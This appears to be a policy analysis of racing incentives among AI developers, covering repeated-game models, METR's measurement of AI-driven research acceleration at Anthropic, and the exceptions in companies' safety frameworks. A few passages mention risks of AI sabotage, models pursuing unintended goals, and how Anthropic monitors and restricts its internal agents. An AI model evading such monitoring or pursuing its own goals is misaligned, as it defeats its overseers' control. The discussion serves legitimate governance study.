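When companies face the same choice every month, one that breaks an agreement can expect its rivals to stop cooperating the next month. Suppose two developers promise to limit internal use, and each threatens to race forever if it catches the other cheating. Payoffs arrive monthly, and the discount factor δ is the value today of one unit of payoff a month from now. If δ is 0.95, a payoff a year away is worth a little over half as much as the same payoff today.

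Keeping the promise forever is worth R/(1 − δ). A developer that breaks it and stays hidden for k months gets T in each of those months and P from then on, which is worth

[T(1 − δ^k) + δ^k P]/(1 − δ)

Restraint holds only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With δ = 0.95, R = 3 and P = 1, a payoff of T = 5 from racing alone makes the right-hand side 0.5, and the agreement holds if a breach is detected within about 13 months. The limit falls to a little under five months at T = 10 and about two months at T = 20. At T = 50, even a one-month delay is too long.

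Internal use is a hard case on all counts. The breach happens on a company's own computers, and rivals can't tell from a model's release how much research it did beforehand. A sudden improvement could come from cheating, but also from a good idea or a new data center. Since the threat is to race forever, acting on a false alarm would end an agreement that both sides were keeping. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness is useful for this reason, though it also weakens the deterrent against cheating.

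The prize may also be large, and it may grow. In the formula, the cheater gets the same T every month. But if each month of lead speeds up the next month's research, the later months of a hidden breach are worth more than the early ones, and the real tolerable delay would be shorter than the formula gives.

A long enough lead could also make retaliation useless. Suppose there is a chance q that by the time rivals discover the breach, the cheater is so far ahead that their racing no longer hurts it, and it keeps getting T. The condition becomes

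δ^k (1 − q) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5 and q = 0.3, the tolerable delay falls from 13 months to about six and a half. At q = 0.5, the agreement can't survive any delay. Askell and colleagues make a similar point without algebra. Repeated games are usually easier to solve than single ones, but very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game that the companies play only once.

### Danger that falls on the racer too

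One reply to this pessimism is that a catastrophe would also hurt the company that caused it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that each choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which might stand for progress in alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good, and this risk generally rises as the gap widens. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

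The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that sums up how dangerous it is to race starting from the threshold:

| Effective hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing; neither firm can keep to the pace of safety |
| Between that and (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; racing by both firms is no longer stable |

The middle row is a stag hunt in which the firms' own choices create the danger. In this model, purely selfish firms can slow down without government involvement if the danger is large enough. Faster safety progress also makes it easier for firms to keep pace with safety, partly because a firm that races then gains less ground over one that doesn't.

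Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its newest capability for a fixed time L before release. A cheater can race unseen for that long and gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. If the hazard is too low, pacing fails however short L is, and if it is high enough, pacing works however long L is. In between, pacing works only up to some longest lag, which can be very sensitive to the hazard. In the simplest case, where the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, their formula with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3 gives a longest lag of about 0.61 units of the model's time for a hazard of 0.9. Cutting the hazard by a third, to 0.6, reduces that lag to about 0.09, roughly a seventh as long. Anything that reveals internal progress sooner therefore helps, which is their case for embedded evaluators.

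In their race model, a hidden AI earns nothing and endangers nobody until release. An AI that does research inside a company can do harm before release, which should make a selfish firm more cautious. It also speeds up its owner's work, which makes cheating more attractive. The race model omits this speedup by giving every firm the same top speed. It's hard to say which of the two omitted effects matters more, but only the speedup grows as the AI improves.

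This also explains why information was harmful in the Armstrong model and is helpful here. In a one-time race, knowing that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut corners. If the race continues, the same knowledge lets the team notice when the rival breaks an agreement, and the rival knows it would be caught.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), as described by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms in the race, more of the industry's resources go to speed. Above a certain number of firms, the companies race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work) to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe hits a firm whether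 it takes part or not, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Shared danger discourages racing only if one company's restraint reduces the danger, and that requires the others to slow down in response.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors will sometimes slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. This is the most encouraging result in these models for a company considering holding back alone. But a commitment about internal use is hard to make convincing when nobody outside the company can check whether it is kept.

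In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race in which each firm advances at full speed until it stops for good, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If both firms were rational and could observe each other perfectly, neither would go past a certain level of capability. But if news of a stop travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If one firm stopped first, its rival would get further ahead and the danger would keep growing until the rival noticed.

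They then suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms could either stop at once or race forever. In that case, somewhat faster detection can backfire, because a firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped has less reason to stop first. Very fast detection restores the good outcome. A company considering a pause might take this as a reason to wait and see what others do, but if every company waits, none will pause.

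### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues, all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, list five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. Each factor changes a quantity in the two-developer game.

| Factor | What it changes | For limits on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The chance that the rival limits too | Hard to build, because outsiders can't see how a company uses its models |
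| Shared upside | Raises R | Both gain time for safety work |
| Low exposure | Raises S | Better when the company that holds back can catch up quickly |
| Low advantage | Lowers T | Better when a racer's methods leak |
| Shared downside | Lowers P | Strong if one company's accident would damage the whole industry |

The exposure and advantage rows depend on how quickly rivals copy each other, the f in the lead model. If a careful company could recover a quarter of its deficit every month, as in the example with f = 0.25, it would lose little by holding back, and a rival that raced alone would not benefit for long. Keeping research secret protects a lead by reducing f, but it also makes restraint harder to sustain. Askell and colleagues also warn that being first may not be worth much, since later entrants in many industries have done better than pioneers. If that were true of AI research,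 T would be small and much of the problem would go away.

They ask why drug companies don't abandon safety in the rush to market, and their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive. AI that a developer uses only internally avoids much of this pressure, since it has no customers and is only partly regulated. People outside the company could still sue over an accident, but the damages from a large enough accident would exceed what any company could pay.

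Industries sometimes regulate themselves. Askell and colleagues compare the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties. Self-regulation of this kind would partly solve the trust problem, but it depends on a public authority to back the industry's inspectors.

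They also point out that cooperation in practice comes in degrees, and that a company can break an agreement without meaning to. A limit on using a new model for research would immediately face these problems. An engineer who asks the model to fix a bug in a shared tool has probably not broken the agreement, but an agent that rewrites the whole training program probably has, and there are many cases in between. Without a clear line, rivals won't know when to retaliate.

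### The Race to the Top

Amodei argues that competitive pressure can also push companies toward better behavior, which he calls the Race to the Top. In his account, a company that adopts a responsible practice attracts employees, customers and good press, so its competitors adopt the practice too. He says many of Anthropic's hires came because of some practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said this.

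This raises S, because a company that holds back alone still loses time but gets better staff. If rivals copy the practice to avoid losing people, both sides move toward R. Hiring is a promising way to encourage limits on internal use in particular, because AI researchers care how their future colleagues work, while customers mostly don't see it. But Amodei's essay doesn't say what X was in any of these cases, or how much the companies that copied it gave up. A rival might quickly match a practice that takes little effort, such as publishing a safety report, and still refuse to give up months of research.

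Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works better for the company in front, but that being in front also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is running two races, one toward superintelligence and one toward better practices, and pulls its rivals into both. He considers this a bad trade if the industry's best practices are still far from good enough, as he believes they are. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could therefore raise standards from second place without pushing the frontier forward as hard.

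The strength of this objection depends on how much of the effect on standards a company would lose by dropping to second place, and on how much the field would slow down if it did. Nobody has measured either. The lead model suggests that the slowdown could be substantial, since followers gain from whatever leaks out of the leading company. Mowshowitz is also a little suspicious of the hiring story. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to say they admire X, so other companies may overestimate how much it matters. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

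For internal use, the mechanism has the same weakness as the agreements, because a job candidate can praise a company's promise to delay using new models in research but can't check that the company keeps it. People who take the job can find out, and some later move to competitors, but that is a slow way to detect a breach when the tolerable delay may be only a couple of months.

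## How much AI speeds up research inside the companies: the measurements

The temptation to race depends on how much a company's own models speed up its research. Developers publish figures on this speedup, but outsiders can rarely check them. The main exception is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026 after eleven weeks with the company's internal data.

### What METR examined

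METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the list of data they could see, which includes test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcount, staff surveys, the amount of code engineers merged and the company's spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, so it relied on Anthropic's own test results for those models.

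METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access and tokens (the units developers use to bill for model use), according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Bot Mutiny's unsigned article *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work.

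The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted each model's score against time, dating unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could start using them. It found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong post, uses a redrawn version of METR's chart to estimate the newer slope at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

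METR's overall conclusion is more cautious than the interval suggests. Most of the staff on the project think that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. A well-specified task, such as a coding problem, has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR is unsure how far the finding applies to messier work.

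### How firm the estimate is

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the analysts' choices, such as which models to include and how difficult to assume the benchmark tasks are relative to one another. When METR varied these choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR said most of the alternative assumptions about difficulty fit the data about equally well. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says almost every version still came out at around twice as fast. Both can be true, but the lowest estimates would mean very little acceleration.

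The philosopher Toby Ord has a different objection, which Rodriguez calls the strongest she has seen. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and a bigger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, Ord finds that progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before. A one-off jump should not change the slope afterwards, so later models can help settle the matter. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Their scores made a lasting change look more plausible. The LessWrong post finds that a jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if the later slope is also 1.63 times as steep.

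These readings give an acceleration factor of 1.4, 1.63 or 1.9, so under all of them Anthropic's models are improving faster than they used to. The case for a factor near 2 is weaker and depends partly on evidence that METR could not publish. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic left in the published version.

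METR also lists ways it could have missed some of the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has at times understated real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where growth in Anthropic's test scores has not sped up much even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The tests may also be becoming too easy to show further gains, since a model that already solves nearly everything can't score much higher. In METR's later evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

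### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A faster slope could have several causes. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster than before, which rules out the simplest explanation. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. METR calls this estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff have no consensus on the number. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

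The timing gives some support to the larger role for AI. Progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Rodriguez says that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. In the interviews, one researcher described a plausible mechanism, saying that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI help they now try far more ideas.

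The 1.9 compares progress in two periods, while the research speed-up compares work with and without AI help. If AI caused 80 percent of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would have run at about 1.2 times the old pace, and AI help made it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. With the same AI share, AI help would have made progress only about 1.2 times as fast if the true acceleration were 1.3, and a little over twice as fast if it were 3. A company deciding whether to let its newest model do research should care about the research speed-up, which is smaller than the headline figure suggests.

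Anthropic's employees reported much higher numbers in informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji. On average, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice the average for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The company as a whole also gains less productivity than individual employees do, because experiments still have to wait for chips and many fail.

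METR had criticised a staff survey before it saw these, in its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The company was using the survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low, so METR has discounted staff opinion both when it supported that argument and when it pointed to dramatic gains.

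In METR's own survey of AI use, also from May, the typical respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI tools but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR expected this gap, because some of the extra work that AI makes possible was not worth doing before. Respondents estimated that AI tools multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these self-reported gains.

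In its June essay, Anthropic said that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if each line of code is as good as it was before 2025, this increase more than doubles an Anthropic researcher's effective output in all the standard economic models he tried. A simple model of this kind raises the increase in code to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is a third of research, eight times the code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If coding is a fifth, output rises by about half. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His estimate also concerns a single researcher's output, which can double while the AI models improve by less.

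### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR agreed in advance that Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and which findings depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its broad conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

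Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a longer explanation by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work. He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks METR worries about worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

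These reasons make sense only if Anthropic believes that its rivals don't already know what is speeding up its research and could use the information if they did. A competitor might find less in the full report than Anthropic fears, but the company's judgment still supports the idea that knowing how to automate research is a competitive asset. To protect this knowledge, Anthropic is willing to weaken the public case for findings that McCandlish says largely match his own. In the lead model, rivals catch up more slowly when such knowledge stays private.

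The redactions don't show whether safety or competition mattered more, because either would be a reason to hide the same facts from other developers. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Showing the full report to a government would be a better test of motive, since rivals need not learn what it says. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should ask to see the report and use a subpoena to get it.

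METR saw no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its picture of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The redactions also keep outside readers from weighing that conclusion. The conclusion matters because a speed-up that soon hits a limit would give a company much less reason to race than one that keeps growing.

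### The companies' own figures

Anthropic had published a lower estimate before METR's. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a large gain from AI but put it at less than a doubling. The private version, which METR read, had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. "Less than 2" is correct, but METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

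The estimated speed-up in Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model, rose during the autumn. According to Mowshowitz, the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more, and the October card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR said its own figure is higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer unreleased models. Adding a few models moved the estimate by 0.2 within weeks, so the estimate is sensitive to which models are included, and outsiders who study only released models miss some of the speed-up.

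Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which had Claude leading 26 percent of the company's research work in August, relies on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. A share of work is hard to convert into speed. Even if the 26 percent were a share of staff time and Claude did all of that work instantly, this alone would make research at most 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74 percent would still take as long. Claude also helps with much of that other work, so the total gain could be larger. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the index and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His projection deserves little confidence because it extends a few months of data by more than a year.

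OpenAI has not published a comparable speed-up. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward having an AI researcher by March 2028 that would need much less direction.

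| Measure | Latest figure | What it shows | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude wrote at Anthropic | More than 80 percent of merged code, May | Who writes the code | Anthropic's earlier code |
| Merged code per Anthropic engineer | 8 times as much, second quarter | Quantity of code, whatever its quality | Anthropic in 2024 |
| R&D Automation Index | 26 percent led by Claude, August | Who does the research work | Anthropic in February |
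| Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times, October | Pace of capability progress | Anthropic's earlier pace |
| OpenAI's research intern | Reached by September | What kind of task AI can do under direction | OpenAI's own goal |

As the last column shows, every measure compares a company with its own past or goals, so none of them shows a lead over rivals.

### Results on real research tasks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that estimates from benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He uses figures that OpenAI published in September and November, and similar figures that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. They show how often AI completes real tasks inside the companies, sorted by how long each task would take a person. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google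 and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure above the one the company reports, to allow for failed tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.

Benchmarks give much longer task lengths than Naam finds inside the companies. METR's chart puts the 80 percent length for Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. A common method, which estimates the length from a model's score on the Epoch index, gives about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, or 33 and 41 times the lengths Naam finds there. Part of the difference arises because METR measures length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the field might finish up to 10 times as fast. Even a full factor of 10 would leave the benchmark estimates about three times as long as Naam's at OpenAI and four times as long at Google. Naam also finds that the length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June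 to October than well-known forecasts predicted.

His figures are useful because they come from the work that developers most want to automate, but they are weaker evidence against METR's estimate of acceleration than they first appear. METR says AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and not yet through contributions it makes on its own. A person who delegates many short tasks can gain a lot of speed. Suppose a researcher hands over thirty tasks a day that would each take 16 minutes by hand, and 80 percent succeed. The successful ones would have taken 6.4 hours. If writing the instructions and checking the result takes five minutes per task, the researcher spends 2.5 hours on all thirty. With these invented numbers, AI could more than double the speed of this kind of work without being reliable on longer tasks.

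The data are strong evidence against the idea that full automation is close. Full automation would need AI to choose a research direction, run the project for weeks and recognise when a result is wrong. OpenAI's agents need help on most tasks lasting half a day, so they cannot do that yet. Naam had no comparable data for Anthropic and criticises the company for this, calling it "irresponsible" when Anthropic expects AI to double the company's pace of progress soon.

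In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested the harder part of the work by giving agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way.

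Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and both models are older than the ones Anthropic was using in October. But the pattern matches the interviews at Anthropic, where researchers say that AI has made it easier to try out ideas while people still do most of the choosing. A company could get a substantial speed-up from such agents if it has enough good researchers to direct them and discard bad results. The study doesn't compare companies, and its agents used models that any customer could have bought, so it provides no evidence about which company is ahead.

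### Faster than before or ahead of rivals

METR's main estimate has the same limit. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Ord reached the same number by a different method, but the match is a coincidence. Rodriguez gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic may have been catching up with the field, which would make its earlier progress look unusually slow and its later progress unusually fast. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, so their scores understate how good they are.

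The two explanations have different consequences for the race. If Anthropic was catching up, some of its fast year only closed a gap, and it could have improved twice as fast as before and ended the year level with OpenAI. Naam thinks much of the acceleration in the public record was catching up. If Anthropic's models are better than their scores, it may have a lead that the index doesn't show. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced. His check supports the claim that Anthropic sped up, but it couldn't include what other developers had not released.

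Rising investment could also speed up progress at several companies at once. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in the computing power for training, because companies also buy chips for experiments and hire more people. If money explains a good part of the gain, a rival with similar funding can get that part without being better at automating its research.

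Unreleased models are the best place to look for a hidden lead, and the evidence about them is mixed. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the company's index in August, or three weeks to a month of progress. However, on a test of how well a model can replace Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic left out many general skills because it built the model for internal work. If so, a general index would understate the advantage that matters most for building the next model. The test measures work at Anthropic, so the company could also have raised the score by training on that kind of work, without making the model better at research elsewhere.

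Measuring a lead would require scoring the unreleased models of at least two companies on the same tests at the same time, and METR's assessment covered only Anthropic.

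## What companies have promised about internal use, and the exceptions they wrote

Outsiders can't measure a developer's private lead, but they can read what it has promised to do before using a powerful model. These promises are in safety frameworks, the published policies that tie safeguards to what a company's models can do. A company that expected little from automating its research would lose little by promising strict limits on it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have instead each kept some room to respond to less careful rivals.

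### The 2023 pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at higher levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the best-known pledge, that the system "implicitly" required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its safety procedures. The pledge covered training, so it would have applied even to a model that no customer ever used.

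Anthropic (2026) lists the later versions, with its reasons for each, on the policy's web page. When it issued version 2.0 in October 2024, it admitted several lapses in the first year. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

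Anthropic made the policy's rules on research automation more detailed in March 2025, setting two thresholds. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. If it had, the company would have had to identify in writing the most pressing dangers from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic conceded that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

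### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. Semafor's February 2026 article *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for its safety work, and Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from its models. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but does not promise to follow them if others don't.

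*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives two of Anthropic's reasons for not promising to hold back alone. Anthropic argues that if it slowed down to add safeguards while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. This outcome is the low payoff S in the two-developer game.

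The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that its models had reached a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Not admitting it could hide how dangerous the models were. The February determination on Opus 4.6 shows how such pressure could work. When the evidence is unclear and the judgment subjective, a company that faces serious consequences for answering yes can find honest reasons to answer no. Nothing public shows that Anthropic did this.

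Holden Karnofsky, who led work on version 3.0, defended it in a post titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some readers to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned all along that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing even if other developers did not, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

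A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post argued that the impression was reasonable. An earlier piece had described such commitments as a promise to delay development, if needed, until safeguards were ready. The commenter thought it would be odd to read that as a promise to delay only if other companies were also delaying. The commenter also quoted the piece's later warning that voluntary commitments could be too hard to enforce across the board.

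Karnofsky is right that the policy allowed revision, and the commenter is probably right about how most people understood it. The difference matters to rivals, who have little reason to trust a pledge that a company can withdraw when keeping it becomes burdensome. Anthropic could reply that an honest statement of its limits is a better basis for trust than a pledge it would have broken later.

The condition about a significant lead would also allow only a short pause. In the lead model, for example, a company might be four months ahead of rivals that recover a quarter of the gap each month. If the company stopped making progress and its rivals continued at their ordinary pace, its lead would be gone in about 2.8 months. If the rivals had also automated their research and were moving twice as fast, the lead would last about 1.6 months. The top developers' released models are usually less than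 four months apart, so on public evidence the condition would seldom apply.

The condition could also create a new version of the problem Anthropic wanted to solve. Under the old policy, the company had a reason to understate what its models could do. If it must consider a pause only when it is well ahead, it has a reason to understate its lead, which outsiders cannot check. If every company promised restraint on these terms and none thought it was far enough ahead, no company would hold back.

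Anthropic has added some safeguards to version 3.0 since February. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is right, even if the policy does not require it. Later that month it expanded the role of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings. This gives the trust more information, but requesting a review is a much weaker power than stopping a training run.

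Anthropic reviews models before using them internally. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on that review and a long appendix on how the company monitors its own agents. The checks include restricting what agents can reach, reviewing their proposed code changes and blocking some actions. The report covers an unreleased model as well as released ones. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from models with unintended goals more likely to arise from its own use of models than from customers' use, and its own use is what it has the strongest competitive reason to expand.

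### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, explicitly allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer develops or releases a high-risk system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

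The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it can do AI research fully automatically, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months in a row. At the High level, OpenAI promised strong security, mainly to prevent theft. At Critical, it also promised safeguards during development, and it promised to halt further development until it had worked out what those safeguards should be.

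On paper, the clause covers internal use, since it applies to all three areas and mentions rivals that develop a dangerous system as well as those that release one. But OpenAI would find it hard to use against a rival's private research. It would need proof of what the rival was running on its own computers, and enough knowledge of the rival's safeguards to show that OpenAI's were still stronger. The clause is more practical for products, because OpenAI can test a released model.

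That makes OpenAI's written position on internal research stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI's framework would not let it relax its requirements if it only suspected that a rival had automated its research, whereas Anthropic has only to judge that it lacks a significant lead. However, OpenAI has little to relax at the High level, because the framework requires security there but does not limit how much research the model may do. An engineer could give a High model as much of the next training run as it could manage, as long as the model was secured against theft.

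OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level is strict, but that level is five times the 2024 pace, a much higher bar than the doubling Anthropic uses. A company could double its pace, gain a growing lead over its rivals and still be well short of OpenAI's threshold.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind set two critical levels for AI research in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches one if its use substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024, and the other if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. The company had already promised to write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing a model that reached a critical level. The 2025 version extended this promise to large-scale internal use of models that reach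 either AI research level. This is the clearest promise about internal use in any of the frameworks, although the company itself decides whether the safety case is good enough.

Google DeepMind's exception was broader than OpenAI's because it did not require the company to confirm a particular rival's conduct before changing anything. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

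Meta and xAI set no threshold for research automation in the frameworks they published in 2025. Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control. Because the companies had made no promise about research automation, they did not need to write an exception for it.

| Framework | Threshold for research automation | Before internal use | Who decides | If a rival goes ahead |
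|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | AI could replace all research staff at competitive cost, or helps double the pace of progress | The company's own review, plus regular Risk Reports | Management, with review powers for the trust | No promise to pause without a significant lead |
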